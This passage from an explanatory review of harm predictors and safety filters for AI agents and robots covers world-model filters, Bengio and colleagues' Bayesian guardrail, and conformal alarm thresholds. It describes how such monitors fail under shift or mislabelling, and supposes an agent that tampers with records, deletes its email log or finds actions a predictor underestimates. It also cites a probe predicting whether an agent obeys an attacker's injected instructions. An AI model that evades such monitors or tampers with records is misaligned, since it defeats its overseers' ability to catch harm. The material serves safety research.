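Cao and Bansal tested this on a simulated car that entered a slippery zone and went 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. Prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and the new filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

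They also tested ACoFi, a filter that becomes more cautious when its safety values are inconsistent from one step to the next. They object that a value function trained inside a wrong world model can be consistent and still wrong. In the bag example, the value function trained in the faulty model scores a hard pull at 0.5. After the pull, the robot observes a tipping bag, which the same function also scores at 0.5. Because the two scores agree, ACoFi does not become more cautious, even though a spill is now certain. The car crashed under ACoFi for a similar reason.

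In a simulated task with a robot arm, Cao and Bansal made the world model work at the wrong speed or gave it delayed images. Their filter had the highest success rate under these changes. UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled because it treated so many states as unfamiliar. On a real arm that threw a tomato into a bin, they replayed recorded runs 480 times across four filters. With delayed images, their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the next best. UNISafe also did well when the robot jerked the tomato out of its dustpan, which is the kind of unfamiliar action it should detect.

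This method reacts only after it observes an error, so it may be too late if the first surprising step causes the harm. Its guarantee is also weak. It limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often harm occurs. With the settings for the simulated arm, the guarantee is a 95% probability that the error will exceed the radius on at most 47% of the steps in a 100-step run.

### Missing information

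More data can fill some of these gaps. Hansen and Wang adapted their world model to environments it had never seen with as few as 50 real runs, which they chose by finding situations where its predictions seemed unreliable. But extra runs don't help if the code leaves out the fact that determines harm. If the insurer's encoder recorded that the agent had emailed a summary but not what the summary said, a harmless email and the one with the medical lines would have the same code, and a filter would have to block both or allow both at any threshold.

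*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves that when the code omits a quantity that affects safety, every monitor that relies on the code can fail. In roughly the paper's example, the safety margin is 1 − *x*, where the code omits *x* and *x* doubles every second. If *x* starts at 0, it stays there and the system is always safe. If it starts at 0.01, it reaches 1.28 after seven seconds, so the margin is negative and the system has failed. The code and the actions are identical in both runs, and the world model predicts the code perfectly, so neither disagreement nor prediction error can reveal the failure. If *x* shrank over time instead, a fixed safety allowance could cover its largest possible effect.

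In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied missing information on a real robot that held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A filter trained on ordinary camera images failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also had a thermal camera always lifted it. A probe on the ordinary images had seemed adequate because it detected overheating with 87% accuracy, but its balanced accuracy was only 63%.

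The researchers then trained a world model that received only ordinary images but learned to predict thermal images as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures. The model probably learned from the extra training that lifting the pan cools the wax. The filter still could not time the lift precisely, because the temperature was hard to judge from ordinary images.

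In another task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill but not whether the bottle held any rice. The camera-only model had predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. Kim and colleagues then calibrated the filters to let through about 12% of spills. At that setting, the camera-only filter had to block any movement with a predicted spill probability above 2%, while a filter with a touch sensor could allow up to 24%. With either filter, the robot spilled rice in 14% of trials with a full bottle. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the camera-only filter allowed pouring in 18% of trials and the filter with touch allowed it in 60%.

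### How much caution a code requires

An encoder can also discard information that its sensors provided. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) propose using labelled data to measure the effect of this loss. They group transitions with similar codes and actions into cells, then measure the overlap, which is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a harmful one.

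Suppose three cells contain 100 safe transitions. The first cell has 60 safe transitions and no harmful ones, the second has 30 safe and 1 harmful, and the third has 10 safe and 9 harmful. The overlap, which is the share of safe transitions in cells that also contain harmful ones, is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse those 40 safe transitions to block every harmful one. The paper proves that, in general, the overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions such a filter can refuse if it blocks all harmful ones. A trained classifier can make finer distinctions within a cell, so it may refuse fewer.

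The experiment used a simulated ball in a maze with a block in a random position. The block appeared in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. The researchers compared three filter designs. For the first, they trained a classifier on the ordinary world model's encoding. For the second, they added the safety labels to the world model's training. For the third, they trained a separate encoder on the safety labels alone. They calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of harmful actions.

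| Code used by the filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Runs ending in a collision | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 48% | 72% |
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30% | 4% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 1% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 7% | 72% |

Further tests showed why the separate encoder did better. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was harmful in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the ordinary code classified none of the pairs correctly, the one on the jointly trained code classified 10% correctly, and the one on the separate encoder's code classified 86% correctly. The filter on the ordinary code also accepted 15% of the harmful actions that involved the block, a problem hidden by the overall 2%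 limit.

The comparison covers one environment and one world model. The separate encoder also had a different architecture and a much shorter code, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Overlap also depends on cell size. With twice as many cells, it fell to about 85% for the ordinary code and 37% for the separate encoder, which still had the lowest overlap.

### Weighing caution against usefulness

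Making a filter stricter can prevent little harm while leaving many more tasks unfinished. In their test with the red and green blocks, Nakamura and colleagues also tried a filter that estimates the risk of failure directly. Halving its risk threshold reduced failures from 28% to 22% of trials but raised the share of unfinished trials from 4% to 70%. Giving a filter better information, as with the touch sensor and the separate safety encoder, achieved a better trade-off between preventing failures and finishing tasks.

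Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished task matters less than a failure, because a robot that has stopped can try again. This is reasonable for a robot arm at a table but less so for a car in traffic. It is also reasonable for the insurer, because an email does little damage while it waits for a person to check it. But if the insurer's agent needed approval for 38% of its actions, the rate at which UNISafe intervened, it would save staff much less work.

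These experiments all used robots or simple simulations, so the figures may differ for office agents, but the scene pairs are easy to copy. Before choosing a threshold, the insurer could write pairs of runs that differ only in whether the summary contains medical lines, and check whether the predictor scores them differently. If it doesn't, the insurer needs to change what the predictor reads or how its encoder is trained.

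## Bounding the probability of harm when several explanations fit

Several explanations may fit the same past runs but imply very different risks. Suppose the insurer's agent is about to email a summary to a broker, and the company has three theories about when the agent leaks medical details. Theory A implies a 1% chance that this email does harm, theory B 10% and theory C 60%. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping every theory that remains plausible given the data and acting on the one that implies the highest risk.

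They compare this to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. The majority may outvote that member, but the highest risk any member predicts can't be lower than the true risk. Some members are much less credible than others, though, so the method needs a rule for excluding theories.

### Which theories count as plausible

Each theory starts with a prior, its probability before any data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability that the theory gave to the observed runs, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This gives the theory's posterior. Suppose the posteriors are now 0.70 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.05 for C. The average risk, weighted by the posteriors, is

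0.70 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.062.

To find the plausible set, rank the theories from most to least probable and choose a number α between 0 and 1. The theory in place *n* belongs to the set if

P(*n*) ≥ α × (P(1) + … + P(*n*)),

where P is the posterior. Theory B has 26% of the probability that A and B share, and C has 5% of the total. With α at 0.1, the set contains A and B, so the bound on the risk is 0.10. With α at 0.04, the set also contains C and the bound is 0.60. If the insurer blocked emails with a risk above 8%, it would send this one on the basis of the average and block it on the basis of either bound.

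### The bound for independent data

The simpler of the paper's two main results assumes that the runs are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. It doesn't need α. For the action under consideration, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the risk that the theory implies, and picks the theory with the highest product, τ<sub>max</sub>. If the true theory has a prior above zero and no two theories are identical, then after enough data

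P(harm | τ<sub>true</sub>) ≤ P(harm | τ<sub>max</sub>).

The proof starts from the fact that, with enough independent data, the true theory ends up with the highest posterior. If the guardrail still picks another theory, that theory has a lower posterior but an equal or higher product of posterior and risk, so it must imply a higher risk.

In the example, the products are 0.007, 0.025 and 0.030, so the guardrail picks C and the bound is 0.60. If further runs changed the posteriors to 0.98 for A, 0.015 for B and 0.005 for C, the guardrail would pick A and the bound would fall to 0.01.

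The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and with too little the bound can fail. Suppose C is true but its posterior is only 0.01, with A at 0.70 and B at 0.29. The guardrail then picks B and reports a risk of 10% when the true risk is 60%. Rare harm increases the amount of data needed, because the theories mostly predict the same thing. If 2% of runs are harmful and a rival theory puts the rate at 1%, it takes about 770 runs before the expected evidence favours the true theory by 20 to 1.

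### The bound for changing data

The other result drops the assumption of independence. A theory now gives probabilities to whole sequences of observations, so it can describe an agent that changes or a company that opens new branches. Let δ be the chance of failure that the developer will accept. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | τ<sub>true</sub>) ≤ the highest P(harm | τ) for any τ in the plausible set,

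at every step and for every action considered.

The proof shows that the true theory is unlikely ever to drop out of the set. It tracks *W*, which is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. Suppose the true theory gives the next run a 20% chance of harm, a rival gives it 60%, and each has a posterior of 0.5, so *W* is 2. If the run is harmful, the true theory's posterior falls to 0.25 and *W* rises to 4. If the run is harmless, the posterior rises to 0.67 and *W* falls to 1.5. The expected new *W* is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2, the same as before.

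This holds in general. Each observation multiplies *W* by the observation's average probability under the theories, divided by its probability under the true theory. Taking the expectation cancels the true theory's probability and leaves a sum of average probabilities, which is at most 1. *W* therefore never rises in expectation, which makes it a supermartingale. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price on which nobody can expect to profit. By Ville's inequality, a supermartingale that is never negative has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. The plausible set includes every theory with a posterior of at least α, so α has to be below that bound to ensure that the true theory stays in the set.

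If A, B and C each started with a prior of 1/3 and δ is 0.1, α must be below 0.033. The set then contains all three theories and the bound is 0.60. The lower figure of 0.10 came from an α that is too large for the guarantee to hold. The limit on α shrinks as theories are added, so with 1,000 equally likely theories α would have to be below 0.0001.

### Why old data may not help in a new environment

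The guarantee still holds when the environment changes, but the bound may become useless. Suppose the insurer opens a branch that keeps its files as scanned pages. According to theory D, scanning makes no difference and 2% of runs will leak medical details, as in the old branches. According to theory E, the agent can't recognise medical pages in scans, so half of the runs will leak. Both theories give the same probabilities to everything that happened in the old branches. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both priors by the same number, so data from those branches never changes the odds between the theories.

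If the priors are 0.9 for D and 0.1 for E, those are also the posteriors after a million runs in the old branches. With α at 0.05, the bound for the new branch is 50%. If the developer had given E a prior of 0.03, the same α would have excluded E and the bound would be 2%. Choosing α to satisfy the guarantee doesn't remove this dependence on the prior, because α must be below δ times the prior of the true theory, and nobody knows which theory that is. A cautious developer would set α low enough to include E, and the bound would stay at 50% however much old data the company had.

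A few runs from the new branch can change the bound. With priors of 0.9 and 0.1, δ at 0.1 and α at 0.009, four harmless runs there reduce E's posterior to 0.0075, which removes E from the set and lowers the bound to 2%. If E were true, four harmless runs would still happen 6% of the time, which is within the 10% chance of failure that the developer accepted. Someone would have to check those four summaries before they went out.

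Some theories are harder to rule out with labelled data. A commenter on *Bengio's Alignment Proposal*, a forum post about an earlier outline of the idea, gives the example of a theory that predicts harm whenever a person wouldn't understand what is going on. People can reliably label only the cases they understand, so labelled data will hardly ever count against this theory. The commenter expects that a guardrail would paralyse the agent if it stopped every action that any such theory predicts is harmful.

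### Deaths and rewards in the exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a toy bandit problem small enough for exact calculation. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms and receives a random reward each time. This one had 10 arms, each with 10 visible features that were either present or absent. A hidden vector of ten 0s and 1s determined which features added to the reward, and an arm's average reward was the number of those features it had. Each of the 1,024 possible vectors is a theory, and all of them started with the same prior.

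If a reward exceeded a fixed limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. Otherwise the episode lasted up to 25 choices. The agent favoured arms with high expected rewards, so pursuing its goal made an explosion more likely. A guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated risk of explosion exceeded a threshold, and the episode ended if the guardrail blocked all ten arms.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail. The results for the plausible-set guardrail depended strongly on α:

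- With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything. Deaths were frequent, and rewards were higher up to the point where early deaths began to cut episodes short.
- With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so both deaths and rewards were low.
- With α in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk. Sometimes it had more deaths and less reward than the average, and sometimes the reverse.

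The rule for independent data was about as cautious as the plausible set with a low α, although the rule's assumptions didn't hold in this test. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ at 0.1, the guarantee for changing data holds only if α is below about 0.0001, and a guardrail that met this condition would probably have blocked nearly every arm. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the plausible set to the average at settings where the agent could still earn a high reward.

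A separate test, in which the agent chose arms at random and nothing exploded, measured how often the plausible-set estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theory guarantees. But the good overall figure came from the safer arms, and for arms with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. Anyone checking such a bound on a harm predictor should therefore look at the dangerous cases separately.

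In the experiment, the death rate was high at a threshold of 10% even with a guardrail that used the true reward vector. If every choice carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 choices would be about 93%. The theorem bounds the risk of each action, so a developer who wants to limit the risk of a whole run needs a much lower threshold for each step.

### If the true theory is missing

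Both bounds assume that the true theory is on the list, and they can fail if it isn't. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories, one that favours heads and one that favours tails by the same amount. Suppose heads stands for harm and the theories put its probability at 60% and 40%. When there have been 12 more tails than heads, the 40% theory is about 130 times as probable as the other. With α at 0.03, only the 40% theory is in the plausible set, so the bound is 40%, which is below the true risk of 50%. More data doesn't fix this, because the more probable theory will keep changing forever.

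When the true theory is not among the candidates and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on whichever theories fit best overall. But a theory can fit routine office work very well and still be wrong about leaks, because leaks make up so little of the data.

### Computing the posterior

With 1,024 theories, a computer can update every posterior exactly. Nobody can list all the theories about how an office agent might behave, and the paper acknowledges that finding the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior. It suggests training a neural network to approximate the posterior, which adds the network's own errors. An agent might also learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

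In a forum post with the same title as the paper, co-author MacDermott (2024) agreed that the hard part is obtaining the Bayesian oracle, a system that supplies the posteriors and harm estimates. He described the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

A probe may be small enough for approximate Bayesian methods, and one commenter on *Bengio's Alignment Proposal* says that Bayesian logistic regression on a model's activations is quite feasible. Tyagi and Heimersheim's penalty on large weights works like a prior that favours small ones, so their probe is roughly the single most probable set of weights. The Bayesian version would keep many sets of weights that fit the labels and compare their scores on a new run. Another commenter recalled that a 2021 attempt to use this method with a large language model did no better than an ensemble. The theorem still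 wouldn't apply usefully, because any single set of weights would have a tiny prior probability and α would have to be even smaller.

An ensemble like UNISafe's is a practical way to approximate the posterior, but five networks sampled from the posterior in the insurance example would include theory C only 23% of the time.

### Recorded harm and actual harm

The data contain only what someone or something recorded. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories of what the harm variable means. Under the true theory, it is 1 when harm has occurred. Under the rival theory, it is 1 when the records show that harm has occurred. As long as the recording works, both theories predict the same data, so their odds stay at the prior odds. If the recording fails, the data follow the rival theory, so the odds can be expected to shift toward the rival.

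A few labeling mistakes can remove the true theory from the plausible set. Suppose the two theories start out equally probable, and the insurer's reviewers overlook leaks in two runs and label both "harmless". If the true theory gave each of those labels a 10% chance and the rival gave each 95%, the true theory's posterior falls to about 0.01. With α at 0.03, the true theory is no longer in the plausible set, and the guardrail now predicts what reviewers will notice rather than whether harm will occur. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the true theory generated the data.

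The paper's own answer concerns an agent that might tamper with the records. With a small enough α, both theories very probably remain in the plausible set until the first failure. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, it assigns a high risk to any action that would interfere with the records. The guardrail uses the highest risk that any plausible theory assigns, so it can block the first attempt even though the rival theory assigns it no risk. Suppose the insurer's agent proposes to delete its log of sent emails. If the true theory puts the risk at 90% and the rival puts it at 0%, the bound is 90%.

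This works only if the true theory classifies the action as tampering and the records have been correct until then, so it can't fix labels that reviewers have already got wrong. The same commenters also doubt that a developer could tell which theories predict harm. They relate this to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it represents internally when people can't check the answer.

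### From the most alarming theory to the average

Bengio has since developed the idea into a research programme called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes an AI system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, and that can block another agent's actions when their estimated harm exceeds a threshold. The paper leaves open whether this would guarantee safety, especially if the agent hides its goals. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues, however, that a separate filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful system.

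*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal case for the design on behalf of LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads. The guardrail now uses the posterior average over theories instead of the most alarming theory, and compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it does nothing. Suppose the risk in the insurance example is 1% if the agent sends no email. Sending the email multiplies the odds of harm by 6.5 according to the average, and by about 150 according to theory C. Using the average makes the guardrail less likely to block everything, but it no longer specifically protects against harm predicted by a true theory with a small posterior. The paper recommends cautious thresholds to allow for errors in the estimate.

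The new design does more to handle faulty records by storing most sources as claims, such as "the reviewer wrote that this email was harmless". It treats whether the email was harmless as a separate, unknown fact, so an overlooked leak can count as evidence about the reviewer. In a talk summarised as *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), Bengio argued that this separation lets us ask what the system believes instead of what a person would say, though it doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

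Shift remains a problem. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues assume that the candidates include a correct model, and they defend this assumption by allowing any model that someone could write in language, mathematics or code. They also assume that the causal mechanisms at work in the future have already been at work in the past. Even if both assumptions hold, the old data may not distinguish theory D from theory E. A prior that favours short descriptions would probably favour D, because E needs an extra clause about scanned files, but the shorter theory may be false. The paper leaves open whether the data contain enough information to identify a given hazard from the posterior.

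Its main theorem addresses the separate danger that training might produce a predictor that hides harm in a coordinated way. The probability of this is at most *C* × *R*, where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar losses, and *C* limits how much training can increase that share. Neither number can be computed directly in practice, and the paper reports no experiments. To suggest how small *R* could be, it gives the example of a chatbot guardrail that must make 10,000 separate mistakes to cause a certain harm. If each mistake had a 1% chance and they were independent, the probability of making them all would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

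The paper doesn't assume independence, and a gap in the data could easily produce the same mistake thousands of times. A predictor trained without scanned files might miss the medical page for every customer at the new branch. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the safety case does not by itself cover one-off honest mistakes. The paper also excludes errors that come from a lack of data, which are the errors to expect from a harm predictor trained on five harmful runs.

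## Setting the alarm threshold

A score prevents harm only if someone decides how high it must be before the agent stops or a person steps in. Suppose the insurer picks a threshold that catches 90% of harmful runs and also flags 5% of harmless ones. If 1 run in 20 is harmful, about 49% of the alarms will be real, but if 1 run in 1,000 is harmful, only about 2% will be.

For a base rate π, recall *R* and false alarm rate *F*, the share of alarms that are real is

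π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*).

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the insurer would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.09%, without losing any recall, for half of the alarms to be real.

### Why a good ranking can make a poor alarm

AUC gives little information about performance at such low false alarm rates, because it averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless runs. Suppose 6 of 100 harmless runs score above every harmful run and the other 94 score below all of them. The AUC is 0.94, but any threshold low enough to catch a harmful run also flags those six harmless runs. If at most five false alarms are allowed, recall is zero.

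Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found almost exactly this with a probe on a language-model agent. The agent read a tool result containing an attacker's instructions, and the probe estimated whether the agent would carry them out. The probe's AUC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once in up to ten attempts.

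The predictor with the higher AUC can therefore be the worse alarm. Gao trained a probe to predict when a language model would refuse a request, optimizing it to rank well at low false alarm rates. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold set for 10% false alarms, recall rose from 78% to 81% and the actual false alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The approach isn't dependable, though, because a version aimed at 5% false alarms cut recall from 72% to 57%.

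A related problem is that a predictor with too few distinct scores may never raise an alarm. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a system that sorts partial agent runs into a limited number of risk states. With the threshold set for 10% false alarms, 25 of its 48 trained versions raised no alarm on any test run, because so many successful runs had reached the riskiest state that the threshold had to be set above it. In the clearest usable case, recall was 84% and the false alarm rate was 8.8%.

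Checking a run repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless run with ten checks has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The insurer should therefore set its threshold based on the false alarm rate for whole runs rather than single checks.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, limits the false alarm rate without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution. The common version, split conformal prediction, needs a calibration set, which here means *n* harmless runs that played no part in training. If α is the highest acceptable false alarm rate, the steps are:

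1. Score every step of each calibration run and keep the run's highest score.
2. Sort these *n* scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate (*n* + 1)(1 − α) and round up. The score in that position is the threshold.
4. Flag a new run as soon as one of its scores exceeds the threshold.

With 99 runs and α at 0.05, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. If a new harmless run comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined list. It exceeds the threshold only in the top five positions, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

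With 19 harmless runs and α = 5%, (*n* + 1)(1 − α) is 19, so the threshold is the largest score. A new harmless run exceeds it only if it scores highest of the 20, which has a 5% chance. With 18 runs the formula gives 18.05, which rounds up to 19. There is no 19th score, so the threshold is infinite and the predictor never raises an alarm. A finite threshold requires α to be at least 1/(*n* + 1), so a limit of 0.09% would need about 1,100 harmless runs.

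Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used this minimum of 19 in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. In simulation, their robots picked up a needle and placed a ring over a post. On real hardware, the robots pulled back synthetic tissue and inserted a shunt. A world model trained on successful demonstrations scored how unusual each camera view was, given the earlier views and the robot's commands. For each task and camera, the researchers set the threshold at the highest score from 19 successful runs.

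With a camera on the robot's wrist, the system detected 95.6% of 320 failed runs and flagged 2.5% of 80 successful ones. With a fixed camera, it flagged no successful runs but detected only 46.2% of the failures. The limit on false alarms was the same for both cameras.

With such a small calibration set, the threshold depends on a single run. When Huang and colleagues retrained the world model from four random starting points, the wrist-camera false alarm rate averaged 4.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points. A threshold that varies during the run, as SAFE's does, eliminated wrist-camera false alarms but reduced detection to 87.5%.

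The wrist-camera system detected 98.7% of the 230 failures that the researchers caused deliberately, for example by making the gripper open, but 87.8% of the failures that occurred naturally. Its alarms came about a second after the failure began, on average, so it mostly detected failures rather than predicting them.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 5% limit is an average over all the calibration sets the insurer might have collected. A particular set of 19 may contain only low-scoring runs. If runs are independent, the chance that the actual false alarm rate exceeds 10% is 0.9<sup>19</sup>, or about 14%. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%, the insurer needs *n* independent harmless runs, where 0.95<sup>*n*</sup> is at most 0.05. Gao calculates that this takes 59 runs.

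Gao ran into this problem with agents that operated customer-management software. Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, and even a 10% limit on the false alarm rate requires 29 at the same confidence. The threshold was therefore infinite. Gao did not count the false alarm rate of zero as a success, because the monitor could never raise an alarm.

Calibrating on harmless runs also does not limit missed harm, as the fixed camera example showed. To limit misses to 5% in the same way, the insurer would need at least 19 harmful runs that it had not used for training. It would take each run's highest score from the period when someone could still have prevented the harm, then set the threshold at the lowest of those 19 scores. If it used all five of its harmful runs for this, it could guarantee at best a limit of one miss in six, and it would have none left for training.

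The two limits may also conflict, because a threshold low enough to catch 95% of harm may flag half of the harmless runs. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, check both limits together. They accept a threshold only if the calibration results would be unlikely for a threshold that broke either limit. If no threshold passes, the method sets none, and the developer learns that the predictor isn't good enough.

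They tested this on a robot probe, using 14 ways of dividing simulated tasks into familiar and unfamiliar ones. Each calibration set had 66 to 90 successful runs and 92 to 120 failed ones. For most targets, the method found no acceptable threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 divisions. Where it found one, both limits held every time on new runs of familiar tasks.

However, the limits were loose, allowing false alarm rates of 10% to 50%. Using the formula for the share of real alarms, Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that the minimum share would be between 58% and 71%, depending on the limits. But about 58% of the runs on these simulated tasks failed, so flagging runs at random would have matched the lower figure. If only 1 in 1,000 runs failed, even the limits behind the 71% figure would guarantee a minimum of only about 0.2%.

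### How a new environment breaks the guarantee

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new run with any calibration run would not change the probability of the data. Independent runs from one unchanging environment are exchangeable. If scanned files make harmless runs at a new branch score higher, those runs rank at the top more often and the false alarm rate rises above α. If scores fall, false alarms become rarer, but the predictor may also miss more harm.

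In Gao's test with the attacker's instructions, thresholds meant to give at most 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20% on new user tasks. If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the chance of a rate of at least 18.7% would be only about 0.2%.

Robot failure detectors have had more trouble meeting false alarm targets. Podolinsky and colleagues found that the highest-score rule met its target in 57% to 71% of the task divisions on familiar tasks, and in at most 21% on unfamiliar ones. Their own method met its target on unfamiliar tasks in 40% to 86% of the divisions where it set a threshold, but the comparison somewhat favours their method because it set none in the most difficult divisions. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which presents another robot monitor, acknowledges that exchangeability holds only approximately between familiar and unfamiliar tasks, and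 describes calibrating on familiar tasks as standard practice.

A better score can reduce false alarms in a changed environment even before anyone resets the threshold. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) used a score that measures how much two separately trained copies of a robot's control model differ in their next actions. They set thresholds from 10 or 20 successful runs per task, then tested them in settings that included changed scenes. Their score left 81% of successful runs unflagged. Two scores based on unfamiliar observations, one from FAIL-Detect and one that forms half of FIPER, left only 58% and 54% unflagged, because unfamiliar objects are often harmless.

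### Reweighting the old runs

One repair gives more weight to the old runs that resemble those in the new environment. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration run by its likelihood ratio, which is how common such runs are in the new environment divided by how common they were in the old one. The method then adds up the weights from the lowest score upward and sets the threshold at the score where the sum reaches 1 − α of the total, which includes the new run's weight.

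The researchers tried the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with prediction ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Without a shift, the ranges contained it 90.2% of the time. When the researchers created a shift by oversampling some kinds of measurement, the figure fell to 82.2%, so the ranges missed the true value nearly twice as often. Reweighting with the true likelihood ratios raised the figure to 90.8%, though results varied more from trial to trial.

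The variation increases because a few runs carry much of the weight. Suppose 5 of the insurer's 100 calibration runs involve scanned files, while half of the runs at the new branch will. Each scanned run then has a weight of 10 and each of the others about 0.53. A common formula for the effective sample size is (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², which gives 19 here. A new scanned run also has a weight of 10, which is 9% of the new total of 110. Since this is more than 5%, the threshold for scanned runs is infinite, and the insurer would keep its guarantee only by never flagging them.

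*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) points out that reweighting, like the ordinary method, guarantees coverage only on average over calibration sets. A guarantee for a particular set can require much more calibration data. In one of the paper's examples, the likelihood ratio is about 21 in one small region and 0.99 everywhere else, yet simple bounds are as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller.

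Reweighting assumes pure covariate shift, in which the chance of harm given a record stays the same. It also needs accurate likelihood ratios, which a developer can estimate from many unlabelled runs in both environments. If the old branches had no scanned files, no weighting could make up for that. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a similar method for a change in the base rate. A threshold calibrated only on harmless runs doesn't need that correction, because such a shift doesn't change what harmless runs look like.

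### Allowing for the worst shift in a range

A developer who can't describe the shift may still be able to limit its size. Robust conformal prediction chooses a threshold that works for every distribution of scores within a set distance of the old one. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, summarise a version with two limits. Any score may move by up to ε, and a share ρ of the runs may change in any way at all. With *n* calibration runs, the threshold is the score at quantile level

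1 − β + ρ, where β = α + (α − ρ − 2)/*n*,

plus ε. Suppose *n* is 100, α is 0.05 and ρ is 0.02. The level is then 0.99, so the insurer would take the 99th score and add ε, whereas the ordinary rule would take the 96th score and add nothing. If ρ were 0.05, no finite threshold would work, because the 5% of runs that may change in any way could all become false alarms.

The guarantee holds only if the real shift is within the limits, and Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know its size without prior knowledge. They suggest estimating it from a few runs in the new environment or treating it as a setting to adjust by trial. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms also makes it easier for a harm predictor to miss harm.

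### Thresholds for the observed environment

Rahaman and colleagues' own method needs less of this extra margin because it calculates a new threshold for each environment. They assume that something observable, such as traffic density, indicates which environment the system is in. In their simulation, a car had to predict where two other vehicles in a two-lane corridor would go. The threshold determined how much space to leave around each predicted position.

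The system measured the average sideways speed of the other vehicles over a short initial period. A generative model learned what prediction errors to expect at each speed. During a drive, the model generated synthetic errors for the observed speed, and the system applied conformal prediction to these errors, adding a margin for the model's inaccuracy. With 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors, each planning step took less than half a second, compared with 42 milliseconds for planning alone.

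The researchers made ten environments with increasingly different driving, trained the generative model on five and kept the other five for testing. They wanted the predicted regions to contain the vehicles' actual paths 90% of the time. A fixed threshold from the original environment led to frequent safety violations when the car planned its whole route in advance. Synthetic errors without the robust margin also led to violations. With the margin, the system met the 90% target in all ten environments and had almost no violations.

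This test was favourable because the environments differed mainly along one dimension, the system could measure it, and four of the five test environments lay between ones used for training. The insurer could calculate a threshold from a branch's share of scanned files in the same way. But if the new branch also used a different language model for its agent, a threshold calculated from that share alone would not account for the change of model.

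### Adjusting the threshold during use

Online adjustment needs no description of the shift. After run *t*, the program updates the threshold *q* by

*q*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *q<sub>t</sub>* + η(*e<sub>t</sub>* − α),

where *e<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if there was an alarm and 0 if not, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.1, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.095 and each quiet run lowers it by 0.005.

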